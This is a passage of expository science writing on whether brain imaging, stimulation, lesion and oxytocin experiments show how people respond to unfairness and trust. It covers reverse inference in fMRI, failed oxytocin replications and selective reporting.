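Emotional tasks activate the upper front network more than the lower one, but nearly all other tasks activate the upper one too. Activity there is therefore not evidence of emotion, and the correlation for inferring emotion from it is slightly negative. Activity in the lower front network is a better sign of emotion, and also of taste and smell. Wager and Barrett also tied the lower front part to broad states such as excitement in an earlier meta-analysis of emotion, pain, attention switching and working memory.

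An emotional interpretation of the ultimatum game results would therefore be more plausible if the activity were in the lower front part. This is hard to tell because the centres Chang and colleagues report for the two front parts are about 8 mm apart, and fMRI researchers commonly blur their images by about that much before analysing them.

### Is the cingulate selective for pain?

Counting studies in a database, even thousands of them, doesn't settle whether a brain region is selective for one mental process. The dispute over the dorsal anterior cingulate, another region that responds to unfair offers, is an example. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that this region is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected at length, and they replied.

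The first disagreement is statistical. For each place in the brain, Neurosynth gives a z-score for the association between activity there and a word such as "pain". Lieberman and Eisenberger compared the scores of different words, and wrote that they were asking whether there was accumulated evidence for the reverse inference, not how large the effects were. Yarkoni replies in *Still not selective* that a z-score only indicates how confident one can be that an association isn't zero. With enough studies, a small association gets a high score. Calculating how probable pain is when the cingulate is active requires Bayes' theorem and a prior probability of pain.

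The choice of prior then affects the answer more than the brain activity does. The word "pain" appears in about 3.5 percent of the studies in Neurosynth. With that as the prior, activity in most voxels of the dorsal anterior cingulate raises the probability of "pain" to at most 10 percent, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3. With a prior of 50 percent, which the Neurosynth website uses for every word, the same Bayes factor gives 75 percent. Yarkoni considers neither prior realistic, because the share of studies about pain doesn't show how often people in a given experiment feel it. "Motor", which appears in about 18 percent of studies, has lower z-scores than "pain" in most of the region but is the more probable topic when the region is active.

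The other disagreement is about the word "selective". Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguish a strong sense, in which only pain activates the region, from a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest do. They say they meant the weak sense, but Yarkoni thinks this stretches the word too far. The weak sense is awkward because whether a region is selective depends on which alternatives the researchers listed, so a region can stop being selective when somebody adds a term. The weak claim may still be worth making if researchers list the alternatives alongside it.

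A larger database would not remove these problems. Neurosynth counts words in papers written by researchers who already have views about what each region does. If researchers who find insula activity tend to write about emotion, their reverse inferences become part of the data, and later readers will find support for the same inferences in it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't correct for confirmation bias in the literature. They also say that it works for broad categories such as emotion but has little ability to tell disgust from fear, let alone one reaction to a low offer from another.

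### Disgust, attention or a broken norm

Researchers have instead varied the game so that different explanations of the insula activity predict different results. If the activity reflects anger or disgust at being cheated, it should depend on who the victim is. If it reflects the detection of a broken norm, it should occur no matter who the victim is, and even when the responder can do nothing about it. A third explanation is that the insula responds to anything salient, meaning anything that draws attention.

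In *Disentangling self- and fairness-related neural mechanisms involved in the ultimatum game*, Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Civai and colleagues had 23 people respond to splits of €10. In some rounds the money was for the participants themselves, and in others it was for the next person to take part. In control rounds, they could accept or turn down the same sums as free money. Participants rejected unfair offers about as often on behalf of the other person as for themselves. In an earlier experiment with the same games, Claudia Civai and colleagues had found that unfair offers made people sweat more when they were the victims, although they didn't reject more of them, so a difference in arousal needn't produce a difference in rejection.

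The left anterior insula was more active when participants rejected offers than when they accepted them, whether the offers were for themselves or for someone else. A region at the front of the medial prefrontal cortex showed an extra response in the ultimatum game only when the offers were for the participants themselves. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the insula promotes fair behaviour, whoever benefits, and that the medial prefrontal region deals with the emotions of being treated unfairly.

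The insula result is statistically fragile, however. The cluster contained 111 voxels and needed more than 109 to be significant, even in a search limited to regions the researchers had named in advance. For each kind of victim separately, the effect passed only an uncorrected threshold. People can also feel anger on someone else's behalf, so the experiment does not rule out emotion in general.

Equality and context also seem to matter separately. *Neural segregation of objective and contextual aspects of fairness* (2011) reports an ultimatum game in which changes in the social context made people more or less willing to accept identical offers. Activity in the posterior insula tracked the objective inequality of an offer, and the effect of context appeared in the posterior and middle insula. These areas, like the insula activity in the orphanage experiment, lie behind the one that Sanfey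 and colleagues reported. The claim that "the insula responds to unfairness" may therefore combine several responses in different parts of the insula.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Money talks*, varied fairness and the amount of money independently, and found that the amount changed the response to fairness in the left and right insula. A signal of fairness alone would not depend on the amount, although a signal of how much the unfairness matters to someone might.

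### Rejection that punishes nobody

Rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer and also makes the outcome equal. In the impunity game, rejection does neither, because the responder gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share. A responder who turns down 10 out of 50 ends up with 0 while the proposer still gets 40, which is even less equal than accepting.

For *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* (2015), Cheng, Zheng and colleagues scanned 32 people who switched between the two games from round to round. Participants rejected about 63 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 43 percent in the impunity game. In both games, the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate were more active for unfair offers than for fair ones, and more active when participants rejected unfair offers than when they accepted them. The DLPFC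 was more active for rejections only in the ultimatum game, where rejecting had consequences for the proposer.

In the impunity game, high insula activity accompanied the less equal outcome, which is a problem for Hsu and colleagues' suggestion that it precedes the more equal one. A response to a broken norm remains a good candidate explanation for the activity, since unfair offers break the norm in both games. Rarity is a poor explanation, because two thirds of the offers in each game were unfair. Salience is harder to exclude, because unfair offers probably still stood out more than even splits.

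The impunity results also don't show that insula activity is anger. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) ran both games with real proposers, who could offer either half or 20 percent and did not know which game the responder was playing. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. If anger alone drove rejection, they should have rejected more offers there. Frowning, measured with electrodes on the face, did not predict rejection either.

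The question is still open. Some earlier experiments found roughly equal rejection rates in the two games, and *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* uses anonymous versions of the game to argue for the conclusion in its title. The large gap between 43 and 6.5 percent may partly reflect what proposers learned about the responders' decisions. Cheng and colleagues told participants that the proposer would learn of each decision, so a rejection could at least send a message. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, proposers learned only their total points at the end.

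None of these designs removes a simpler difference in how long people take to decide. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, point out that the fMRI signal adds up over time, so a region's measured activity tends to increase when it works for longer. If people think longer about an unfair offer, or about one they are going to reject, regions involved in thinking about any offer would look more active. The extra activity would then result from the slow decision rather than cause it.

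The experiments count most against the idea that the insula response is simply disgust at being cheated. Detection of a broken norm explains more of the results, including those on third parties and the impunity game. But the results don't show that the insula responds specifically to broken norms, because a general response to events that matter and call for a decision would produce much the same data.

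### The case for reverse inference

Several philosophers and neuroscientists think criticism of reverse inference has gone too far. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study from 2023, accepts that many researchers wrongly inferred mental conflict from activity in the anterior cingulate, which physical or mental effort also activates. But it says it is overly pessimistic and unwarranted to conclude that all reverse inferences are invalid.

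The most persuasive defence of such inferences is Florian Hutzler's argument that researchers know what task the participant was doing when the region was active. They therefore need to know how often the region is active in that task when the process is absent, and the rate across all of neuroimaging is a poor guide to that. As an invented example, suppose the insula is active in 60 percent of ultimatum game rounds in which the responder perceives a broken norm, and in 15 percent of the others. The Bayes factor is then 4. Using the literature-wide rate of one third instead of 15 percent would lower it to 1.8.

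Poldrack and Yarkoni largely grant the point. They accept, for instance, that a certain pattern of activity during a reading task may indicate that someone is decoding written words, but they doubt that this inference holds outside the task. For fairness, the inference is already difficult within the task. Nobody has the equivalent of the 60 and 15 percent, and neither the rate across all tasks nor the task itself can provide these numbers. Estimating them would require rounds of the game in which researchers know by some other means whether the responder perceived a broken norm.

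Edouard Machery defends a form of reverse inference that doesn't need a prior. He argues that researchers should compare hypotheses by asking which makes the observed brain activity more likely. The third-party experiment is a good example. If insula activity reflects wounded pride, it should drop when somebody else is the victim, but if it reflects a broken norm, it shouldn't. The result favours the norm explanation. This is a reasonable way to choose between two explanations, but it can still favour one of them when the true explanation is something nobody included, such as salience.

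Poldrack himself says the reasoning can be useful for discovery, and connects it to abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Fabrizio Calzavarini and Gustavo Cevolani have since distinguished a weak version, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong version, which treats the hypothesis as justified. Sanfey and colleagues' interpretation did very well by the weak standard, since it prompted many of the experiments in this section. Headlines about a disgust response to unfairness depend on the strong version, and the evidence that the interpretation meets that standard is poor.

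Independent behavioural evidence can also make a reverse inference more credible by raising the prior. In Poldrack's example, Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from brain activity during moral dilemmas, but also found that people took longer to approve of personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge. The slower responses support the inference only to the extent that they are a good sign of emotion. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, argues that the imaging evidence for Greene's theory of moral judgment has the same reverse inference problem, because the brain regions involved take part in many processes.

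### Patterns instead of places

A region contains many voxels, and two processes could activate it equally strongly but in different patterns. Pattern decoding uses these differences. Researchers train a classifier on the activity of many voxels at once, then test whether it can identify a mental state in scans not used for training. The classifier is the brain imaging counterpart of a probe on a language model. Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan treat pattern-based reverse inference as distinct from the location-based kind that Poldrack criticised, and as more promising.

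The main advantage of using a classifier is that its error rate is known, unlike that of an informal argument that insula activity means disgust. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a classifier that was trained on some people's scans to identify which of eight tasks they were doing. It then identified the task in other people with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. A later classifier chose among 26 task comparisons and was right more than half the time.

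However, a classifier can only choose among the options its designers gave it. One trained to tell disgust from happiness will label the brain's response to a ringing phone as one or the other. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* adds that these classifiers usually achieve their accuracy by working in a narrow context, and that there is little evidence their patterns carry over to new laboratories, experimental designs and populations. High accuracy in one experiment therefore doesn't show that the pattern indicates the named process outside that experiment.

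Testing a classifier on a different kind of event is more demanding. If the insula's response to an unfair offer is a form of disgust, a classifier that has learned to separate disgusting from neutral experiences should also separate unfair offers from fair ones. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and another group of colleagues used this logic in a 2016 experiment with pain, disgust and unfairness, and reported activity patterns in the insula and cingulate shared by all three.

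The insula's response to unfairness resembles its response to both disgust and pain, so the resemblance to disgust is not enough to rescue the original interpretation. The common element could be unpleasantness or the attention that any unpleasant event attracts. To tell these apart, researchers would need to add events that are just as striking but pleasant, and events that are just as unpleasant but not striking. A pattern that passed those tests would be readable and specific, but that would not show that people use it when they decide to reject an offer.

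## Stimulation, lesion and oxytocin experiments

To find out whether people use a brain region when they decide, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the choices change. They can't operate on healthy volunteers, so many experiments on fairness use transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that induce small electric currents in the cortex below. A slow series of pulses suppresses activity there, and the suppression outlasts the series by about half the series' duration.

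### Disrupting the right DLPFC

Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, used TMS to test two accounts of what the DLPFC does when people respond to unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues had suggested that it represents the goal of making money and competes with an emotional urge to reject. If so, suppressing the DLPFC should make people reject more unfair offers. On the rival account, the urge is to take the money and the DLPFC helps people uphold fairness despite that urge, so suppressing it should make them reject fewer.

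The 52 participants were responders in an ultimatum game over 20 Swiss francs, in which proposers could offer only 10, 8, 6 or 4 francs. Before playing, each participant received 15 minutes of TMS over the right DLPFC, 15 minutes over the left DLPFC, or a sham treatment. The left-side group controlled for discomfort, because real TMS can be unpleasant enough to affect mood. Each participant played 20 rounds with different partners. The partner chose the offer in half of the rounds, and a computer generated it at random in the other half.

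The table shows how often participants accepted 4 francs from a partner who had chosen to offer so little:

| Treatment | Participants | Accepted 4 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Right DLPFC | 19 | 44.7% |
| Left DLPFC | 17 | 14.7% |
| Sham | 16 | 9.3% |

The money-making account predicts the opposite. Seven of the 19 people in the right-side group accepted every unfair offer, and nobody in the other groups did. The right-side group also accepted unfair offers almost as quickly as fair ones, while the other participants took much longer. Yet after the game, all three groups rated an offer of 4 francs as about equally unfair, so the right-side group apparently accepted offers they recognised as unfair.

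Offers from the computer helped to rule out the possibility that the stimulation made people more likely to accept any offer. Participants accepted 4 francs from the computer about two thirds of the time, so acceptance could have risen, but the three groups did not differ significantly. Rejecting the computer's offer could not punish anyone for being unfair. Knoch and colleagues conclude that the right DLPFC matters when the wish to punish an unfair person competes with the wish for money.

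The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. The comparison between right and left stimulation, which controls for discomfort, was only just significant (P = 0.049). Participants also rated fairness after all 20 rounds, when the suppression, which lasts only seven or eight minutes, may have been wearing off. And people might use the right DLPFC to pursue any goal that conflicts with an immediate reward, such as keeping to a diet. In that case, rejecting unfair offers would depend on the region even though it isn't specific to fairness. HealthDay greatly overstated the result in its headline, *Study Spots the Brain's Selfishness Off Switch* (2006).

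Other experiments have found a similar gap between judging and acting. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review, describes one by Buckholtz and colleagues in which participants decided how severely to punish criminals. Suppressing the right DLPFC led them to choose milder punishments but did not change how much blame they assigned. The review also covers experiments that found the opposite effect on punishment. In one, reducing activity in the right DLPFC and raising it in the left led people to give harsher punishments to those who had criticised them. The region may therefore restrain aggression in some settings and support punishment in others.

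### Scanning people after stimulation

Choices alone don't show what TMS changed in the brain, so Baumgartner, Knoch and colleagues (2011), in *Dorsolateral and ventromedial prefrontal cortex orchestrate normative choice*, repeated the experiment with 32 people and scanned them with fMRI while they played. Participants rejected 29.2 percent of the offers of 4 or 6 francs after right-side stimulation, compared with 57.3 percent after left-side stimulation. The scans confirmed that after right-side stimulation, the right DLPFC no longer became more active for unfair offers.

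The insula and the anterior cingulate became more active for unfair offers in both groups, with no detectable difference between the groups, although one rejected only half as many offers as the other. So a normal insula response to unfairness is not enough to make people reject offers at the normal rate, though it may still contribute to the decision. With about 16 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest difference in activity.

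The back part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is far from the coil, was less active for unfair offers after right-side stimulation than after left-side stimulation. In the left-side group, its activity also became more closely coupled to that of the right DLPFC when an offer was unfair. People with a larger increase in coupling rejected more unfair offers (r = 0.42 across both groups), but activity in either region alone did not predict rejection.

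Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial area represents how much a rejection is worth to the person, because in earlier studies activity at nearly the same spot tracked the value of food and other goods. Their argument is again a reverse inference, although the stimulation makes it more plausible that the area is involved in producing rejections.

Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, studied people who could break a norm themselves. They used transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Depending on its direction, the current is supposed to make neurons under an electrode more or less excitable. Raising excitability in the right lateral prefrontal cortex made people share more when the other player could punish them, but less when giving was voluntary.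 Lowering it had the reverse effects. Bownds (2013), in *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation*, quotes the finding that the current did not change participants' beliefs about what the norm required or what punishment to expect.

If a region simply represented fairness, stimulating it should not have opposite effects on two kinds of fair sharing. In a passage in Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms*, the researchers described their finding as a "dedicated neurobiological mechanism" for adjusting to possible social punishment. The effect was particularly strong when the sanctions were social, which supports their description but doesn't show that the region is dedicated to social sanctions. Ruff himself told BrainFacts, in *Neural Circuits of Fair Play Discovered in the Human Brain*, that the region probably coordinates a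 network of areas.

### Pooling the stimulation experiments

Later experiments have given conflicting evidence about what the right DLPFC does. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal Role of the Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Organizational Fairness Perception* that tDCS meant to suppress the region increased rejections in a modified ultimatum game, as the 2003 account predicts. *Cortex Suppression Resolves Motivation Conflict in Favor of Prosociality*, a Neuroscience News article, reports that result from a TMS experiment. In *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal fairness*, stimulation made participants less willing to pay to punish greed or reward generosity, but more willing to reward generosity when it cost them nothing. None of the three mechanisms the researchers had proposed fully explained these results.

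Patricia Christian and Alexander Soutschek pooled ten TMS papers with 358 participants in *Causal role of right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for norm-guided social decision making* (2022). They expressed each effect as g, the difference between stimulation and control in standard deviations, with a negative sign if stimulation made people more selfish. The overall effect was −0.37 (95 percent confidence interval −0.83 to 0.08), which is compatible with no effect, but the analysis had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting an average effect.

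They then divided the experiments by social situation. When participants were reacting to a partner's behaviour or to possible punishment, g was −0.86 (−1.29 to −0.43). For voluntary giving, it was 0.12 (−0.91 to 1.15). A table in the paper lists the ultimatum game results in the wrong direction, as lower acceptance of unfair offers, but the negative pooled effect only makes sense if the calculation used the correct direction.

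This division fits Knoch and colleagues' interpretation well, and *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders*, a tDCS study, also concludes that only responders use the region to restrain self-interest. But Knoch co-authored the reports of three of the six experiments in the first group, and another had only seven participants. Christian and Soutschek also left out *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, in which suppressing the region led people to punish more. They excluded it because the punishers were not the victims, but the exclusion makes the remaining results look more consistent.

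Meta-analysts also disagree about how many negative results are missing from the literature. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, which covers several brain regions, reports minimal publication bias and small effects, including one of −0.19 (P = 0.051) for one type of current. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* pools 81 effects from 33 papers on TMS and tDCS of the right DLPFC. Before correction for publication bias, exciting the region made people less selfish and inhibiting it made them more selfish. The analysis found strong evidence of this bias, and after correction the data favoured no effect over some effect by about four to one.

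A Bayes factor of four is moderate evidence by the convention from the previous section, and its value depends on how the analysts model the missing studies. The correction also removed the effect for reactions to a partner's behaviour, where the evidence had been strongest. Knoch and colleagues' experiment still counts against the money-making account, because it found the opposite of what that account predicts. It is now unclear whether the DLPFC reliably helps people to act fairly, and the true effect is probably much smaller than the jump from 9 to 45 percent.

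### Patients with brain damage

Lesions are another kind of intervention, although researchers don't choose where they occur. In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007), patients responded to 22 proposers, each with $10 to split. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel attribute this to poorer regulation of emotion. The result is hard to reconcile with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that activity in part of the same area was lower when people rejected fewer offers.

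Xiaosi Gu and colleagues later found almost the reverse in *Necessary, Yet Dissociable Contributions of the Insular and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortices to Norm Adaptation* (2015), which compared six patients with ventromedial damage and seven with insula damage to healthy people and to patients with damage elsewhere. The ventromedial patients were less sensitive to fairness and more likely to accept the most unfair offers.

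The insula patients are more relevant to the 2003 claim. They were more sensitive than healthy participants to offers that departed from what they expected, but they adjusted their expectations poorly when the usual offers changed. Gu and colleagues conclude that the insula is necessary for learning a new norm. With seven patients, this conclusion is tentative, but the results are difficult to reconcile with the insula being the only place that registers unfairness, because the patients should then have been indifferent to it.

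Damage can also affect one side of fairness and not another. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage* describes six people with ventromedial lesions, using a model in which players dislike unequal payoffs. The usual version, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, is

u = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own payoff and y is the other player's. The parameter α, often called envy, is the utility a person loses for each dollar they are behind, and β, often called guilt, is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 is $6 behind, so u = 2 − 6α, and rejecting is better if α is above one third. A dictator who is ahead narrows the gap by $2 for each dollar given away, so giving is worthwhile only if β is above one half.

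The six patients behaved as if they felt less guilt, which corresponds to a lower β, while Koenigs and Tranel's patients behaved as if they had a higher α. Someone with both changes would give less as a dictator and demand more as a responder, so it would make little sense to say that this person had simply lost or gained a sense of fairness.

*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews evidence that ventromedial damage also changes personality, emotion and decision-making. Baumgartner and colleagues add that patients differ from healthy people in many ways, that similar lesions often have different causes, and that the brain may reorganise after the damage. Studies of small groups of such patients can easily give conflicting results.

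### When silencing misleads

Even if everyone agreed that suppressing the right DLPFC made people accept unfair offers, it would not follow that the DLPFC performs the computation that leads people to reject them. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy and colleagues demonstrated this problem in zebra finches, songbirds that learn a courtship song.

A small area of the finch brain called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that controls song. Otchy and colleagues severely disrupted the birds' songs by silencing Nif with a drug. When they destroyed Nif permanently, the songs were disrupted at first but recovered by themselves within days, so the birds could evidently sing without Nif. From the drug experiment alone, one would naturally conclude that Nif generates part of the song.

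The sudden loss of input from Nif disrupted the song because it disturbed activity in HVC, the area that controls singing. After a permanent lesion, HVC's activity returned to normal over the same days as the song. Otchy and colleagues found a similar mismatch in rats, where silencing the motor cortex disrupted learned movements, but the same movements recovered after permanent lesions.

TMS resembles the drug more than the lesion, because it changes a region's activity suddenly and briefly. Perhaps the right DLPFC normally sends signals to the ventromedial area, and people reject fewer offers because suddenly losing those signals disrupts that area. The remote change that Baumgartner and colleagues saw is consistent with this explanation, but also with the DLPFC computing something about fairness and passing on the result, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish between them.

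Knoch and colleagues point to people with lasting right prefrontal damage who know how they ought to behave but fail to do so, which suggests more than a passing disturbance. Recovery would not show whether the damaged region normally performs the lost function, since another region could take it over, as components of some language models do after ablation. Otchy and colleagues could identify the cause in finches because they recorded from HVC before and after the intervention, which is rarely possible in such detail in people.

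### A hormone that increases trust

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. Experiments on sheep and prairie voles had linked it to bonding between mothers and their young and between mates, so researchers wondered whether it might also make people more willing to trust strangers. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested this with a nasal spray in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005).

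The participants were men who inhaled either 24 units of oxytocin or a placebo, with 29 investors in each group. They played a trust game in which the amount sent was tripled, as usual. Each investor had 12 units of money and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. The oxytocin group sent 17 percent more on average. Thirteen of the 29 sent everything, compared with six in the placebo group.

Kosfeld and colleagues also tested whether oxytocin increased generosity or risk-taking in general. Trustees given oxytocin did not return more, so it apparently didn't make people more generous. In a separate experiment, a random device replaced the trustee, and investors given oxytocin took no more risk than those without it. These controls suggested that oxytocin affected trust in particular. The main difference was less secure, with P = 0.029 in a one-tailed test and 0.058 in a two-tailed one. The insula result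 from 2003 had the same weakness.

*Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (Leng, Leng and Ludwig, 2022) reports that the paper became the most cited ever written on oxytocin. Paul Zak, one of its authors, later wrote a popular book about the hormone, *The Moral Molecule*. Many researchers treated the finding as established. For example, *U-Shaped Relation between Plasma Oxytocin Levels and Behavior in the Trust Game* (Zhong, Monakhov and colleagues, 2012) called the effect of the spray on trust-related behaviour "robust".

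In their own study, they measured oxytocin in the blood of 1,158 students who had played the trust game, and found no tendency for students with more of it to send more money. Students in the highest and lowest fifths for oxytocin sent about 16 percent more than those in the middle fifth, but this U-shaped pattern explained only about 1 percent of the variation in trust. Natural levels in the blood may not affect trust the way an oxytocin spray does, but these results don't support the idea that more oxytocin means more trust.

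It is also unclear how the spray would affect behaviour. Leng and colleagues note that 24 units is about as much oxytocin as the human pituitary gland contains, and that inhaling oxytocin raises its concentration in the blood far above normal. Many organs respond to oxytocin, so an effect on behaviour could begin outside the brain. As with TMS, a change in behaviour after the spray would not show where or how people normally produce that behaviour.

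### The envelope experiments

A laboratory in Louvain, Belgium, reported a far larger effect of oxytocin in 2010. Men answered questions about their sex lives and put the questionnaire in an envelope. They could leave the envelope open, seal it, or seal and tape it, which the researchers scored as 3, 2 and 1. Most men given oxytocin left it open, while most given the placebo sealed and taped it.

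The effect was so strong that the laboratory planned to use the task in later experiments to check whether oxytocin was active. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports that two attempts to replicate the effect failed. Members of the original team co-wrote the paper.

| Experiment | Men | Average score with oxytocin | Average score with placebo | Effect size (d) |
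|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 2.53 | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| First replication | 95 | 2.13 | 2.19 | −0.10 |
| Second replication | 61 | 2.06 | 2.14 | −0.15 |

The placebo scores changed more than the oxytocin scores, so the original effect came largely from an unusually suspicious placebo group. Lane and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that the experimenter in the first experiment knew who had received which spray and may have unintentionally treated the groups differently. In the replications, neither the experimenters nor the participants knew.

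The replications differed from the original experiment. In the first, for example, the men evaluated the experimenters instead of describing their sex lives. But if the original effect had been real, 14 participants would have been enough to detect it. Together, the replications gave d = −0.12, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.19. This rules out a large increase in trust but not a small one. The researchers calculated that detecting a small increase would take more than 1,400 participants.

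### Reviews, unpublished results and a registered replication

In 2015, Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough reviewed the evidence on oxytocin and trust and identified six studies that had failed to replicate the 2005 trust game finding. They concluded that the evidence did not reliably connect oxytocin with trust. Lane and colleagues' pooled estimate from seven trust game studies was d = 0.077, with an interval from −0.124 to 0.278. Kosfeld and colleagues had found an effect of about 0.51, well above that interval.

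Published studies may still give too favourable a picture, since researchers often leave negative results unpublished. *Is There a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?* (2016) reports all eight oxytocin studies that Anthony Lane and the Louvain laboratory ran between 2009 and 2014, with 453 participants and 25 different tasks. The average effect was close to zero, although the papers they had managed to publish gave a more positive impression. The researchers wrote that the experience had turned them from believers into sceptics.

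This case shows how a literature can become unrepresentative without anyone inventing data. Each decision to put aside a disappointing study, or to submit an encouraging one, can seem reasonable at the time. We can't infer from one laboratory how many results others withheld.

Defenders of the original finding had one strong objection to the failed trust game replications. In the 2005 experiment, participants waited together after taking the spray and could talk for about five minutes, but the later studies omitted this contact. If oxytocin increases trust only after people have met, those studies could not have found the effect.

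Carolyn Declerck and colleagues tested this directly in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020). They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and their team included Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper. Some participants had the brief contact and others had none. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* (Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues, 2021) reports that Declerck and colleagues calculated they needed 166 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Kosfeld and colleagues had used 58 investors.

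Oxytocin did not increase trust in the contact condition, where the original finding implied it would. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the claim of a general effect on trust "can no longer be endorsed" (quoted by Leng and colleagues). In an exploratory analysis, they saw a possible increase among people who were not very trusting to begin with, but only without contact. The objection had led people to expect the reverse.

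### Does it depend on the person or the situation?

A common reply to these failures is that oxytocin increases trust only in certain people or situations. This is plausible, since many drugs affect some people more than others, but almost any pattern of results would fit it unless researchers say in advance who should respond and when. Declerck and colleagues did this in their test of social contact, which made it valuable.

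Xu, Becker and Kendrick (2019), in *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals*, argue that oxytocin's effect depends on the situation. They accept that a general effect on trust is hard to defend, and propose that oxytocin makes people conform more to members of their own group and to experts. In one of their experiments, men given oxytocin accepted more advice on everyday social problems from female psychological counsellors, whether or not the advice was better than their own solution, but did not rate the counsellors as more trustworthy.

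Xu and colleagues say that studies of conformity within groups have given consistent results, unlike studies using the trust game. But conforming is different from trusting, so the conformity studies support a new claim, not the original one about trust. They also point out that trust studies disagree about the role of context. In one experiment, oxytocin kept people trusting after a betrayal, but in another its effect disappeared once the partner seemed unreliable.

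To look for differences between people, Kurokawa and colleagues gave 192 men oxytocin or a placebo, let them talk to each other, and measured the hormone in their saliva. In the trust game, investors given oxytocin sent 8.1 units on average and those given the placebo sent 6.9, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.08, one-tailed). Of the 48 investors in each group, 20 given oxytocin and 11 given the placebo sent the maximum every time (P = 0.04, one-tailed).

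The researchers then separated the oxytocin investors by how much the hormone had increased in their saliva. The 36 with a large increase sent the maximum significantly more often than the placebo group, and the 12 with a small increase did not. This seems to support the reply, but few effects would reach significance in a group of 12. To show that sensitivity matters, Kurokawa and colleagues would have needed to compare the two oxytocin groups with each other. Those groups averaged 8.4 and 7.4 units, a smaller difference than that between the oxytocin and placebo groups as a whole.

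Kurokawa and colleagues also report a stronger effect in men with fewer autistic traits. Only seven investors in the oxytocin group scored high on those traits, and an earlier study of a different social skill had found that oxytocin mainly helped men with high scores. None of the group differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Kurokawa and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results fit either an effect that varies from person to person or no effect.

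Leng and colleagues suspect that researchers turn to such explanations because they hesitate to contradict famous papers. Their example is a test in which people infer emotions from photographs of eyes. An early study reported that oxytocin improved scores from about 26 to 27 out of 36. A later study found that it lowered scores, and the researchers attributed the discrepancy to the complexity of oxytocin's effects, without suggesting that the first result might have been a false positive.

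## Selective analysis and reporting in brain imaging

The oxytocin literature became misleading partly because researchers published some experiments and left others unpublished. In brain imaging, similar selection can happen within a single experiment. A scan produces tens of thousands of measurements, and researchers must decide which ones to test, how to process them and which results to report. Noise can be mistaken for a finding as a result of any of these decisions.

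### A dead salmon in the scanner

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment on a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, looking for clusters of at least three neighbouring voxels that each passed a threshold of P < 0.001. They found one cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

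The salmon's "activity" was noise, which pushes some voxels in any scan past an uncorrected threshold. Researchers can correct for this by limiting the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the scan. They can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Bennett and colleagues tried both, and no voxel in the salmon passed, even when they relaxed the limits from 5 to 25 percent.

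The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50,000 voxels, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000001. This is usually too strict, because neighbouring voxels have similar values, so the tests don't amount to 50,000 separate chances of error. All the major analysis packages include less strict methods.

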